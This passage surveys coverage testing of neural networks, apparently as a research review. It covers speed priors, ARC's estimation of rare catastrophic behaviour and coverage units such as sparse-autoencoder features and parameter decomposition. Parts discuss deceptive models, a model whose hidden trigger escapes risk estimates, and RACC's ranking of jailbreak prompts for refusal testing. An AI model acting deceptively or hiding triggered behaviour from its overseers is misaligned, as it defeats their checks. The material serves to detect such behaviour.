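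### Speed priors

A speed prior favours models that reach their answers in few steps. Like a trace prior, it is meant to make deception less likely without anyone having to observe it, but for a different reason. *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice* (Bricman, 2022) describes the argument that deception takes longer than honesty. To say what people would believe, a model has to work out how they would reason, which takes more steps than looking up what it knows.

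We can measure the speed of a circuit by its depth, the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. The door circuit has a depth of 2. Removing the faulty gate leaves the depth at 2, because the circuit computes *late* in parallel with *access* and *fire*. A speed prior based on depth would therefore not penalize the fault, but a trace prior would. If the check came at the end of the longest chain, both priors would penalize the fault, because we can always replace a result that is constant throughout training with a fixed value, which takes no time to compute.

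A speed prior also encourages memorisation more than a trace prior does. Looking up an answer is faster than calculating it, so a speed prior favours tables of answers to the training examples, which may be useless for anything else. A trace prior does not penalise long calculations, and with the q rule it would even penalise a table whose entries had each been used only once or twice.

Preferences for speed already exist in machine learning. Bricman mentions adaptive computation time, in which a network learns how many steps to use on each input and is penalised for using too many. Some networks can also produce an answer from an early layer. But time pressure makes a model less accurate, and some undesirable behaviour is fast. Working out what will please people at first glance may take much less time than working out what they would want after careful thought. The basic argument also weakens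 if a model can reuse its conclusions, because following a deceptive policy might take hardly any extra steps once training has built it into the weights.

### Estimating rare behaviour without an example

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of alignment, is trying something more ambitious than looking for idle parts. It wants to estimate how likely a model is to do something catastrophic even when nobody can find an input that makes it happen. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines the quantity as

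P(C(M(x)) = 1), for inputs x drawn from a distribution D

where M is the model and C is a detector that outputs 1 if the model's action would be catastrophic. The obvious method is to run the model on many inputs and count the catastrophes, but this fails if they are too rare. Suppose a model does something terrible once in ten million uses. A million training runs would probably not reveal it, since the chance of even one occurrence is about one in ten, yet a billion uses after release would produce about a hundred.

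ARC's alternative is to work out the probability from the model's structure. In the door circuit, weekends make up 28 per cent of the examples and nights 33 per cent. If the two are independent, the faulty gate comes on 0.28 × 0.33, or about 9 per cent of the time, though it never came on in training. There is no valid card and PIN about 40 per cent of the time, so the door opens wrongly in roughly 4 per cent of cases, leaving fires aside. This estimate is right for a wide distribution in which any hour can fall on any day, but wrong for the training examples, where the true figure is zero because they include no weekend nights. The developer therefore has to choose a distribution broad enough to include the conditions that matter after release.

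The reduction in samples is greatest for very rare events. ARC's 2025 agenda, *Competing with sampling*, gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

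The estimates don't have to be precise, because ARC expects that even a skilled deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for the real world, and that this would make its chance of catastrophe far higher than an honest model's. Harmful plans are complicated, so an honest model is very unlikely to produce one by accident.

A more conventional method has so far done better in experiments with trained language models. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested ways to estimate the probability that a small model, with one, two or four layers, would produce a particular rare token. ARC used eight kinds of input, including random English words and fragments of Python, and for each kind chose 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so simply counting how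 often the token appeared in that many runs would nearly always give zero.

Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If an input that triggers the event is a thousand times more likely under the altered distribution, it counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. A method closer to ARC's aims came second. It splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then pair the first part from one sample with the second part from any other, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simple baseline fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. It was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

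Importance sampling, the winning method, still has to find inputs that cause the event, a requirement ARC wants to avoid. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, because the outputs behave like random numbers.

By May 2026 one method had clearly succeeded, though only on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a plain layered network from its weights, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm was more accurate than sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, and in some cases it matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events.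 With roughly the computation needed for N samples, its error was sometimes below 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer than one in N, where sampling is nearly useless.

The algorithm tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from layer to layer, and it relies on the simpler ones mattering most. This holds when the weights are random, but training can make particular complicated correlations important, and an algorithm that drops them may be badly wrong. ARC gives the example of a network that computes a hard-to-predict yes or no, computes it again in the next layer and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that processes one layer at a time, and has not kept the information about how the first answer was computed, will put the chance of agreement at 50 per cent.

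This is also why ARC does not expect to find deception by examining neurons separately. An ARC researcher wrote in a 2026 overview of its work that a single neuron can't be deceptive, and that checking neurons one by one would miss deception because it arises from how the components interact. ARC plans to record each piece of structure as it appears in the weights during training, then pass the record to the estimator as advice. The finished weights may not be enough, since cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

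ARC considers a universal machine, which, like an interpreter, can run any program. It asks for a single estimator that could predict the average output of whatever program the machine is given, within a time limit. The estimator would also receive an explanation of the program that is not much longer than the program itself. Such an estimator would work for every kind of neural network. It would also avoid the weakness of trace priors, because the explanation would describe the program and not just the machine running it. ARC has not built one, and its researchers do not yet know how to write such explanations for trained networks in general.

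Even a perfect estimator would depend on the distribution of inputs. ARC gives the example of a model that waits for a particular event, such as someone publishing the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. If the developers can't produce the solution themselves, any distribution they write down will assign it almost no probability, and the estimated risk will be close to zero until somebody solves the puzzle.

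## Which units should be covered

A coverage figure is a fraction, so it depends on what the tester counts in the denominator. Software testers count lines or branches because a program's text is already divided into them. A network is divided into neurons, and most coverage criteria so far are based on those. But two networks can compute the same function with different neurons, just as two programs can with different lines.

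### One program written two ways

Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, measured how much this matters in aircraft software. Their smallest example combines three yes-or-no inputs:

```
Version 1
    e   = a or b
    out = e and c

Version 2
    out = (a or b) and c
```

The two versions always give the same output. Writing T for true and F for false, with a, b and c in order, the tests TFF, FTF, FFT and TTT satisfy MC/DC for version 1, because each line gets the combinations it needs. They do not satisfy it for version 2, because c is false in the first two tests, which makes the output false whatever a and b are. The tests therefore cannot show that either a or b affects the output on its own. If the programmer should have written "a and b" instead of "a or b", all four tests still pass, but any set of tests that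 satisfies MC/DC for version 2 exposes the mistake.

For six real or near-production avionics systems, Rajan and colleagues generated tests that reached all the achievable MC/DC on a version with many intermediate variables, then ran the same tests on a version without most of them. Average coverage fell from 100 per cent of what was achievable to 70.5 per cent, and for one cockpit display system it fell to 13.6 per cent. Covering the second version of that system took 463 tests instead of 23. Two toy programs showed almost no drop because their conditions were already simple.

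In software, people can settle the matter by agreeing on which form of the program to measure. Whalen, Heimdahl and colleagues (2008), in *On MC/DC and Implementation Structure*, recommend measuring MC/DC on the version without the intermediate variables. That does not remove every problem. Whalen, Gay and colleagues (2013), in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report that tests satisfying MC/DC frequently ran faulty code but failed at the third of Voas and Miller's steps, because the effect did not spread any further.

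### One network with different neurons

The three-neuron network computes h1 + h2 − 2h3, where h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(y) and h3 = ReLU(1 − x − y). The table shows how rewriting the network without changing its output for any input affects the coverage of a single test, (0.6, 0.6).

| Change to the network | Neuron outputs | Coverage, threshold 0 | Coverage, threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0 of 3 |
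| Two copies of h3, each with outgoing weight −1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 |
| Eight copies of h1, each with outgoing weight 1/8 | 0.6 nine times, 0 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0 of 10 |
| Incoming weights of h1 and h2 times 10, outgoing weights divided by 10 | 6, 6, 0 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

Even the difference between on and off can be a matter of convention. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), a residual network, which adds a layer's input to its output, can replace h3 with h4 = ReLU(x + y − 1) and compute

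output = h1 + h2 − 2(1 − x − y) − 2h4

The outputs are the same as before, but h4 is on where h3 was off. The test (0.25, 0.25) used to cover all three neurons, and now it covers two.

Pattern coverage is less affected, because none of these changes moves a boundary, so the seven activation regions stay the same. But other changes can affect it without changing the network's output. Suppose we add two neurons that both compute ReLU(x − y), with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions always cancel, but they add a boundary along the line x = y, which cuts three of the regions in two. Full pattern coverage then takes ten tests instead of seven.

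Nobody is likely to rewrite a trained network just to raise its coverage score. But in practice, if one network has 80 per cent coverage and another has 60 per cent, we still know little about which has been tested better.

### Which changes of coordinates a network allows

We can reorder the neurons in a ReLU layer without changing what the network computes. We can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number if we divide its outgoing weights by the same number. But we cannot rotate the layer, which would replace its neurons with mixtures of them, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have sums of 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the sums become 1.41 and 0, ReLU leaves both unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. It therefore matters which quantities the neurons hold. Smooth activation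 functions allow fewer of these changes. We cannot rescale a GELU neuron this way, and in a gated neuron we can rescale the quantity that passes through the gate but not the gate's own sum.

The residual stream of a transformer is the running total that each block reads from and adds its result to. Nothing in the network acts on its entries one at a time. If we rotate everything the blocks write into the stream and undo the rotation wherever they read from it, every number in the stream changes but the model's answers stay the same. Transformers usually rescale the stream before each block, but they do so by its overall size, which a rotation preserves. Any separate scaling of the entries can be moved into the next layer's weights. A count of the entries above zero is therefore arbitrary. The same applies to the layered networks' outputs, which Ren and colleagues included in their count.

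Researchers call a set of coordinates privileged if the architecture encourages features to line up with it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the distinction matters in practice. They looked for the smallest set of units that explains whether the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or a plural verb, replacing the activity of all other units with its average. The set was about a hundred times smaller when the units were neurons inside the layered networks than when they were entries of those networks' outputs.

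### More features than neurons

A privileged neuron can still respond to unrelated things. Here is a way to store six features in four neurons, by giving each feature its own pair:

| Object in the picture | Neurons that switch on |
|---|---|
| dog | 1 and 2 |
| car | 1 and 3 |
| tree | 1 and 4 |
| boat | 2 and 3 |
| face | 2 and 4 |
| clock | 3 and 4 |

Each active neuron outputs 1. The next layer detects a dog by computing ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1), where n1 and n2 are the outputs of the first two neurons, and it detects the other objects in the same way. A picture of a dog gives 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else, so the code works as long as each picture contains one object. Neuron 1 responds to dogs, cars and trees, which are otherwise unrelated.

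Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, if each feature is assigned a pair of neurons, 100 neurons provide 4,950 possible pairs. Superposition is useful when features are rare, because two of them then seldom appear together. Features in trained networks usually involve many neurons to different degrees, so a direction in activation space is a more natural description of a feature than a list of neurons.

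A tester can reach 100 per cent neuron coverage with one picture of a dog and one of a clock, which between them switch on all four neurons, although four of the six objects have never appeared. A single picture with both a dog and a clock switches on every neuron at once, so the next layer's output indicates that all six objects are present. Pei and colleagues relied on the idea that each neuron extracts its own feature. This is false in this network, and the obvious remedy is to count features instead of neurons.

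### Directions taken from harmful prompts

RACC, short for representation-aware coverage criteria, counts directions. It is meant for testing whether language models refuse harmful requests. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, compute it as follows:

1. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model and record the activations in four middle layers.
2. In each layer, they use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions, all at right angles to one another, that capture most of the variation among those activations.
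3. For a test prompt with activations h, the strength of direction v is v · (h − m), where m is the average over the 100 prompts.

Three of the six criteria adapt neuron criteria to directions. They count the directions whose strength exceeds a threshold, the directions that rank in the top two for at least one prompt, and the ranges of strength that the tests reach. The other three measure combinations of directions, such as the share of all pairs that are active together in at least one prompt. In one model, several of the leading directions had recognisable themes, including deception, workplace harassment and weapons.

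Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful prompts, added four kinds of prompt to it, and averaged the change in coverage over three models with about 7 billion parameters. SorryBench and ORBench are collections of harmful prompts.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
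| Rewordings of existing ones | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless instructions | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless instructions add little to a RACC score, but they raise scores under neuron criteria more than anything else does. Those higher scores are accurate, since harmless instructions do exercise new parts of the model, but they make neuron criteria useless for this purpose. In one application, Wei and colleagues selected half the prompts from a pool in which half were rewordings or harmless. On SorryBench, about 70 per cent of the prompts they selected by RACC score were useful, compared with 25 per cent for neuron criteria, which is worse than picking at random.

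The evidence that RACC recognises jailbreaks is weaker. On SorryBench, jailbreaks raised coverage only slightly more than other harmful prompts did, and for one of the three models the difference was practically zero. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so the tests don't show whether coverage rises because a prompt is dangerous or because it is unusual. It is also discouraging that, among the ORBench prompts tried on one model, a polite question about how the model protects user data from hackers added the most to the count of active pairs.

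RACC's directions also describe how the 100 chosen prompts differ from one another, so the score depends on which prompts were chosen. When the tests came from categories of harm that the 100 prompts did not include, the score was 25 per cent lower than when the categories matched. Wei and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that RACC measures meaning, but it also means that a type of harm nobody thought of will add little to the score, even if the model handles it badly. Scale is again a problem. With the same threshold, the starting prompts covered about half of the directions in two models and at least 99 per cent in the third, where more tests could hardly raise the figure. Wei and colleagues offer a version that sets its thresholds from the 100 prompts.

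### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. For activations x, it computes the strengths f = ReLU(Wx + b) and then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

where each d is a direction and k is much larger than the number of entries in x. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ), which keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, usually with a language model's help. For the four-neuron network, an ideal autoencoder would find six features, and the dog and the clock would cover two of six instead of four of four.

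Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used such features to look for gaps in ten standard benchmarks. They divide a feature's total activation on a benchmark by the average total over all features, so a score of 1 means average coverage. With an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, most features scored low and a few scored very high. Discussions of English football were among the best covered. All ten benchmarks missed 314 features, about 1 per cent, including some about legal matters and some about the assistant's own instructions and role. Many gaps are harmless, since a mathematics benchmark does not need to cover football. A language model rated at most about a third of the features as relevant to any one benchmark. Still, the method matches how Hayhurst and colleagues want engineers to use code coverage, which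 is to write tests for other reasons and then check what they missed.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, applied the idea to training data. Their measure is

feature activation coverage = (relevant features the dataset activates) / (relevant features a large reference collection activates)

Li and colleagues used a language model to select the relevant features. For a detector of toxic requests, it kept a feature for questions about robbery and dropped one that responded to the word "According". Across training sets, coverage correlated at 0.95 with the finished detector's score. The sets also differed in other ways, so a second experiment is more convincing. It fixed the number of new examples at 200 and increased the share of missing features that these examples covered from 30 to 100 per cent, and the detector improved at each step.

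Coverage worked as a target here, whereas raising neuron coverage had turned nearly half of a set of digits into 8s. This is probably because a language model wrote each new example from a description of the missing feature, so the text still made sense. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) similarly uses common and rare features to choose training images. But even if varied training data improves a model, varied tests may not find more of its faults. Li and colleagues also suspect, based on early results on mathematics and programming, that features from a single layer are not enough for complicated reasoning.

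### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Researchers choose the length of the feature list. One feature with strength 2 and two identical features with strength 1 rebuild the same activations and incur the same penalty, so training does not favor the shorter list. Longer lists also tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. Either way, the denominator of the coverage figure changes while the model stays the same, as it did when we copied neurons.

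The list of features can also vary between training runs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction quality often came close to its final level with far less than the full data, but the features kept becoming more reproducible as data was added. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while its features still depend on the particular data used to train it. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility directly whenever a claim rests on particular features. Bohacek and colleagues repeated their own analysis with an autoencoder from another model and found a similarly lopsided distribution, which supports the overall pattern but doesn't confirm any single gap.

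Rare features are the most serious difficulty for testers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that an autoencoder recovers concepts that are absent or extremely rare in its training data less reliably than common ones. Coverage should reveal exactly these rare concepts, but a concept with no feature of its own never appears as a gap, just as missing code does not lower code coverage. Bohacek and colleagues concede that their method finds gaps only among the concepts the autoencoder represents. The usual reply is to train specialised autoencoders on more of the relevant text, but this requires knowing in advance what is relevant.

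Some results also give reason to doubt that the features are better than simpler units. Arora and colleagues used an improved way of estimating each unit's influence and needed only about 200 neurons to account almost completely for the choice of verb, as few as with autoencoder features. They add that neurons are part of the model itself, whereas an autoencoder always leaves some of the activations unexplained. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which concerns satellite data, 151 of 159 known classes each had at least one weakly matching entry in the raw representation. Principal components matched 153, and different autoencoders matched between 111 and 146.

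Neither result is decisive. A small set of neurons can control a choice of verb even if each neuron also has several other functions, but a tester who wants to know what an uncovered unit represents needs that unit to have only one. The satellite comparison used a lenient criterion for a match, trained each autoencoder only once, and could not count features outside the list of known classes.

### Parts of the weights

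Features describe the information passing through a network, so they are more like a program's variables, as the researcher Chris Olah has suggested, than its lines of code. The weights are the better candidate for the lines. In 2025 Braun and colleagues began a line of work called parameter decomposition, which aims to identify the parts of the weights a network needs for each input. Their method, as described in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights and keeps only the most influential components active on each example. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less computation and is less sensitive to its settings.

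Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model, although a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, or subcomponent, measures how much of the incoming activations lies along v and writes that amount along u. Another network learns to give each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. If the importance is 0, removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, should not change the model's output.

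Subcomponents count as unused only if any combination of them can be removed without changing the output. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to a score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so both count as used. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal changes the output most, and training reduces that effect.

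Using subcomponents as the units solves some of the rewriting problems. Eight copies of h1 always have the same output, so a single subcomponent that reads all eight together can replace them. The number of units in use is also steadier. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate what a layer computes, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

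In the main experiment, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them, or 2.1 per cent. Some had obvious roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions like "and" and "but". Two that direct attention to recent tokens mattered for more than 96 per cent of tokens, so almost any test would cover them.

Coverage could then be measured as the share of subcomponents that were important in at least one test. The inference from code coverage would hold approximately, because removing a subcomponent that was never important should not have changed any test's result. How closely it holds depends on the decomposition. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept every subcomponent with an importance above zero and removed the rest, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Removals chosen by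 an adversarial search changed the predictions much more when the search ran longer. On a measure where 0 means identical predictions, the difference was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. By contrast, deleting lines that a program skipped does not change its output. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that such combinations of removals are extremely rare and that complete robustness may not even be desirable, though they expect to improve on these results.

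A part that never mattered during training is harder to find than this suggests. The method learns its subcomponents by running the model on data and puts whatever they fail to reproduce into a remainder, which it always treats as unimportant. If a model contained a hidden condition of the kind that worried Jermyn, and nothing in the data triggered it, the condition could end up in the remainder along with the approximation errors. Examining the weights alone would not solve this problem because, as *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains, a matrix usually has many possible decompositions, and the weights do not show which one matches the mechanisms the model uses. The paper narrows the choice by tying each part of the weights to the activation features that it reads or writes, so the units again depend on data.

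### Better units and the faults they miss

Suppose a tester had perfect units for the four-neuron network. Six pictures, one of each object, would cover all six features but reveal no fault, because the network fails only when different objects appear in the same picture. Covering the 15 pairs of features would expose the fault. Counting pairs is practical for RACC because its 64 directions form only 2,016 pairs, but 10,000 subcomponents would form about 50 million. Better units also don't help detect a misplaced boundary, because inputs on both sides of it can use the same weights in the same way.

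So far, better units have mainly made coverage a better measure of diversity. RACC's combined score rose by 52 per cent when test sets of the same size covered ten categories of harm instead of two, while scores on the neuron criteria rose by 1 per cent. There is also some evidence that better units help find failures. Wei and colleagues used both methods to select prompts from a pool of attacks, 70 per cent of which had failed. By the halfway point, RACC had selected 110 successful attacks and the neuron criteria 89. This is useful to a tester with a limited budget, but the method only ranks attacks that somebody has already written.

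Parameter decomposition brings the analogy with code coverage closer, because its units are subcomponents of the network's parameters and the network can process some inputs without using a given subcomponent. Nobody has yet reported the experiments on a large model needed to tell whether the analogy holds. One such experiment would plant a fault in a few subcomponents and check whether the tests that miss it are the ones that leave those subcomponents uncovered.

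## Whether a trained network is a program

A tester's choice of which units to count would be easier to defend if a trained network were itself a program, with parts that do separate jobs. Whether it is one depends on the meaning of "program", which has at least four senses:

- *A function.* Anything that turns inputs into outputs by a fixed rule counts, including a printed table of answers.
- *A text.* A program is a string of symbols that a machine carries out, in a language that fixes what each symbol does. A Python file is an example.
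- *An algorithm.* A program is a procedure built from simple steps, each with its own job, whatever language someone writes it in.
- *An artefact.* A program is something people made to meet a specification, which is a statement of what it should do.

A trained network computes a function, so it is a program in the weakest sense. Coverage depends on more than the function a program computes, because rewriting the program can change its coverage without changing that function.

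We can infer that tests could not have revealed an error in something they never used if we have only a text with parts that can go unused. We can infer that reaching new parts means trying new behaviour only if we have an algorithm whose parts deal with different cases. Testers mostly want coverage as a sign that they are trying new behaviour, so the analogy depends mainly on networks being algorithms. We can blame a wrong output on a fault only if we have an artefact with a job that it fails to do.

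### Weights as a compiled program

When a compiler translates a program, the names and comments disappear and a file of numbers remains, called a binary. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a trained network to such a file:

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor, interpreter or virtual machine (a program that imitates a processor) | Architecture |
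| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron, or direction across neurons |

Nobody could understand a large program by trying every input, but a reverse engineer can often work out what a binary does because its code is a finite description of its behaviour on all inputs. A network's weights are also such a description, but reading them requires knowing what the variables mean. The line y = x + 5 is uninformative on its own, and so is the weight of −2 on h3 in the three-neuron network until we notice that h3 measures how far x + y falls short of 1. According to Olah, finding units with clear meanings is therefore arguably the central task, and superposition makes it hard.

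The comparison of the weights to a program and the architecture to a virtual machine holds up well as a claim about texts. The architecture fixes what every weight does, and the same numbers would compute something else in a different architecture. The comparison also explains why ten random inputs could run every line of a network's Python code, since those lines are part of the virtual machine and not the program it runs.

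The comparison between weights and a binary is less convincing for control flow. A binary includes jump instructions, which determine what the processor runs next, whereas a weight only scales one term in a sum. We can treat each ReLU as a branch, but the ReLUs are part of the architecture, so training can change a branch's condition but can't add a branch. And if the weights act as an interpreter, as in Jermyn's example, the program that matters is the one they interpret.

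### Algorithms built by hand and recovered from training

People can write an algorithm directly into a network's weights. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example based on a puzzle that psychologists set for children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the two results. If each object is a 0 or a 1, this network does the same:

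```
d1 = ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1)
d2 = ReLU(x3 - x4) + ReLU(x4 - x3)
y  = ReLU(ReLU(d1 - d2) + ReLU(d2 - d1) - 0.99*d1 - 0.99*d2)
```

The value d1 is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not, and d2 does the same for the second pair. The output y is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise, so 0 means yes.

A network that gives the right answers may not be running this algorithm, since a lookup table of the 16 possible inputs would give the same answers. A stronger test is to swap an intermediate result for the one from another input. For example, both pairs match in the input (1, 1, 0, 0). We can run the network on this input but replace the outputs of the two neurons that determine d1 with their outputs for (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair does not match. The algorithm would answer no if its first result were changed in this way and its second were kept. In the network,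 d1 becomes 1 and y becomes 0.01, which also means no. If the network and the algorithm agree after every such swap, their internal causes and effects match, and Geiger and colleagues say that the network implements the algorithm.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that the weights of a network trained on this puzzle give no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. Researchers who searched such a network found no groups of neurons that behaved like the two intermediate results, but after rotating a layer, they found combinations of neurons that did.

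In another case, researchers recovered an algorithm that nobody had in mind when they trained the network. Power and colleagues (2022) and Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where counting starts again from 0 after a fixed number of steps, such as 113. A network that trains on 30 per cent of the possible sums soon gets those right and does no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, it quite suddenly gets the rest right as well. By then, its weights place each number a on a circle, at an angle of 360ka/113 degrees, for several values of k. Later layers combine the angles for the two numbers a and b, and the score for each possible answer c adds up terms of the form

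cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

with one term for each k. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1, the next number along scores 0.998, which is almost as good, but with k = 20 it scores only 0.44. Several values of k together therefore pick out the right answer. Disabling parts of the network confirmed that it works this way.

This is an algorithm, and far shorter than a table of all 12,769 sums. But it has no branches and takes the same steps for every pair of numbers, so a single test would cover all of it, which makes coverage useless here. Earlier in training, the network presumably worked more like a table with one entry for each input, and a tester would learn a good deal from knowing which entries the tests had used.

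Both examples are tiny. One has 13 units including its inputs, and the other handles 113 numbers. Researchers have recovered only fragments from large networks. In the image recogniser InceptionV1, for instance, a neuron that responds to cars takes its input from neurons that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, which in turn take input from detectors for simpler shapes.

### Training as a search for programs

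According to one hypothesis, these algorithms are typical and training is a kind of program synthesis, a search for a program that fits the data. The hypothesis has supporters among interpretability researchers and at leading AI labs, though not in machine learning at large. They define a program as a procedure composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Without that limit, a lookup table indexed by the whole input would also qualify. They think the search favours simple programs, which would make training a workable approximation of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Solomonoff induction itself would require unlimited computation, so nobody can run it.

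Apart from the recovered algorithms, the evidence is indirect. Approximating an arbitrary function of a million pixels would take an impossible number of neurons, yet networks of practical size recognise photographs, so the functions they learn must have some special structure, such as breaking down into small steps. Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that a network that does well on new photographs can also memorise photographs with random labels. A search that prefers simple programs would likewise find a rule where one exists and memorise a table where none does. Networks of different designs also tend to develop similar activations when they learn the same task, as if they had found the same solution.

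A network can generalise from real labels and memorise random ones, but this is not specific evidence that it learns programs. A preference for smooth functions, with no steps or parts, could explain both results equally well.

One critic objected that a network is already a program, and that all networks of one design have equally long descriptions, so a preference for short programs makes no sense. Supporters reply by comparing a network to a configurable chip. Every configuration file for the chip has the same length, but one may set up an elaborate circuit and another may leave most of the chip idle. Similarly, a network with many idle or redundant neurons amounts to a smaller program than its weight count suggests.

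Other objections are harder to answer:

- If training had a universal preference for simplicity, the choice of architecture should matter little. In practice it matters a lot.
- Training misses some short programs. A critic recalled an experiment in which the network had to answer several yes/no questions about an image and combine the answers into one by asking whether an odd number were yes. With feedback only on the combined answer, learning stalled at about four questions. With feedback on each question, it worked for up to twenty.
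- Weights vary continuously, but programs do not. If we slowly change h3's outgoing weight from −2 to 0, the three-neuron network starts with a condition on x + y and ends without one, and there is no point along the way at which the condition disappears from the program.

Supporters concede the last point and say that the hypothesis still lacks a definition of a program in a space of continuous weights.

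People who regard trained networks as programs can also answer the objection that most networks look like a mess inside. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running old Atari games, and the methods did not reveal how it worked, although a microprocessor certainly runs programs. A network might similarly be running a program that nobody can read yet. But no failure to find a program could refute this hypothesis, and it doesn't identify any branches for a tester to count.

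### Several programs for one network

Even if a network does run an algorithm, we may not be able to say which one. This network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if exactly one of them is 1, a function known as XOR:

```
h1 = ReLU(x - y)
h2 = ReLU(y - x)
h3 = ReLU(x + y)
h4 = ReLU(x + y - 1)
output = h1/2 + h2/2 + h3/2 - h4
```

An output above 1/4 means yes. If we delete h3 and h4, the remaining network still gives the right answers, and it is natural to read it as "(x and not y) or (y and not x)". If we delete h1 and h2 instead, the answers are again right, but the natural reading is "(x or y) and not (x and y)". Each reading has two inner conditions, and a tester might want to see each of them come out both true and false:

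| Tests (x, y) | "(x and not y) or (y and not x)" | "(x or y) and not (x and y)" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 4 of 4 outcomes | 2 of 4 outcomes |
| (0, 0), (1, 1) | 2 of 4 outcomes | 4 of 4 outcomes |

A pair of tests that fully covers one program covers only half of the other. We could say that the network runs both programs side by side, and measure coverage on both.

That soon becomes impractical. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it for explanations in two ways.

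In the first search, they listed the network's circuits, meaning the subsets of its neurons and connections that link inputs to output. They ran each circuit with everything else deleted, and 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. The neuron h3, for example, outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs, so it is an "or" gate if the cut-off lies between 0 and 1 and an "and" gate if it lies between 1 and 2. A reading of a circuit counted only if each gate's value followed from the gates before it. The average circuit had about 536 valid readings.

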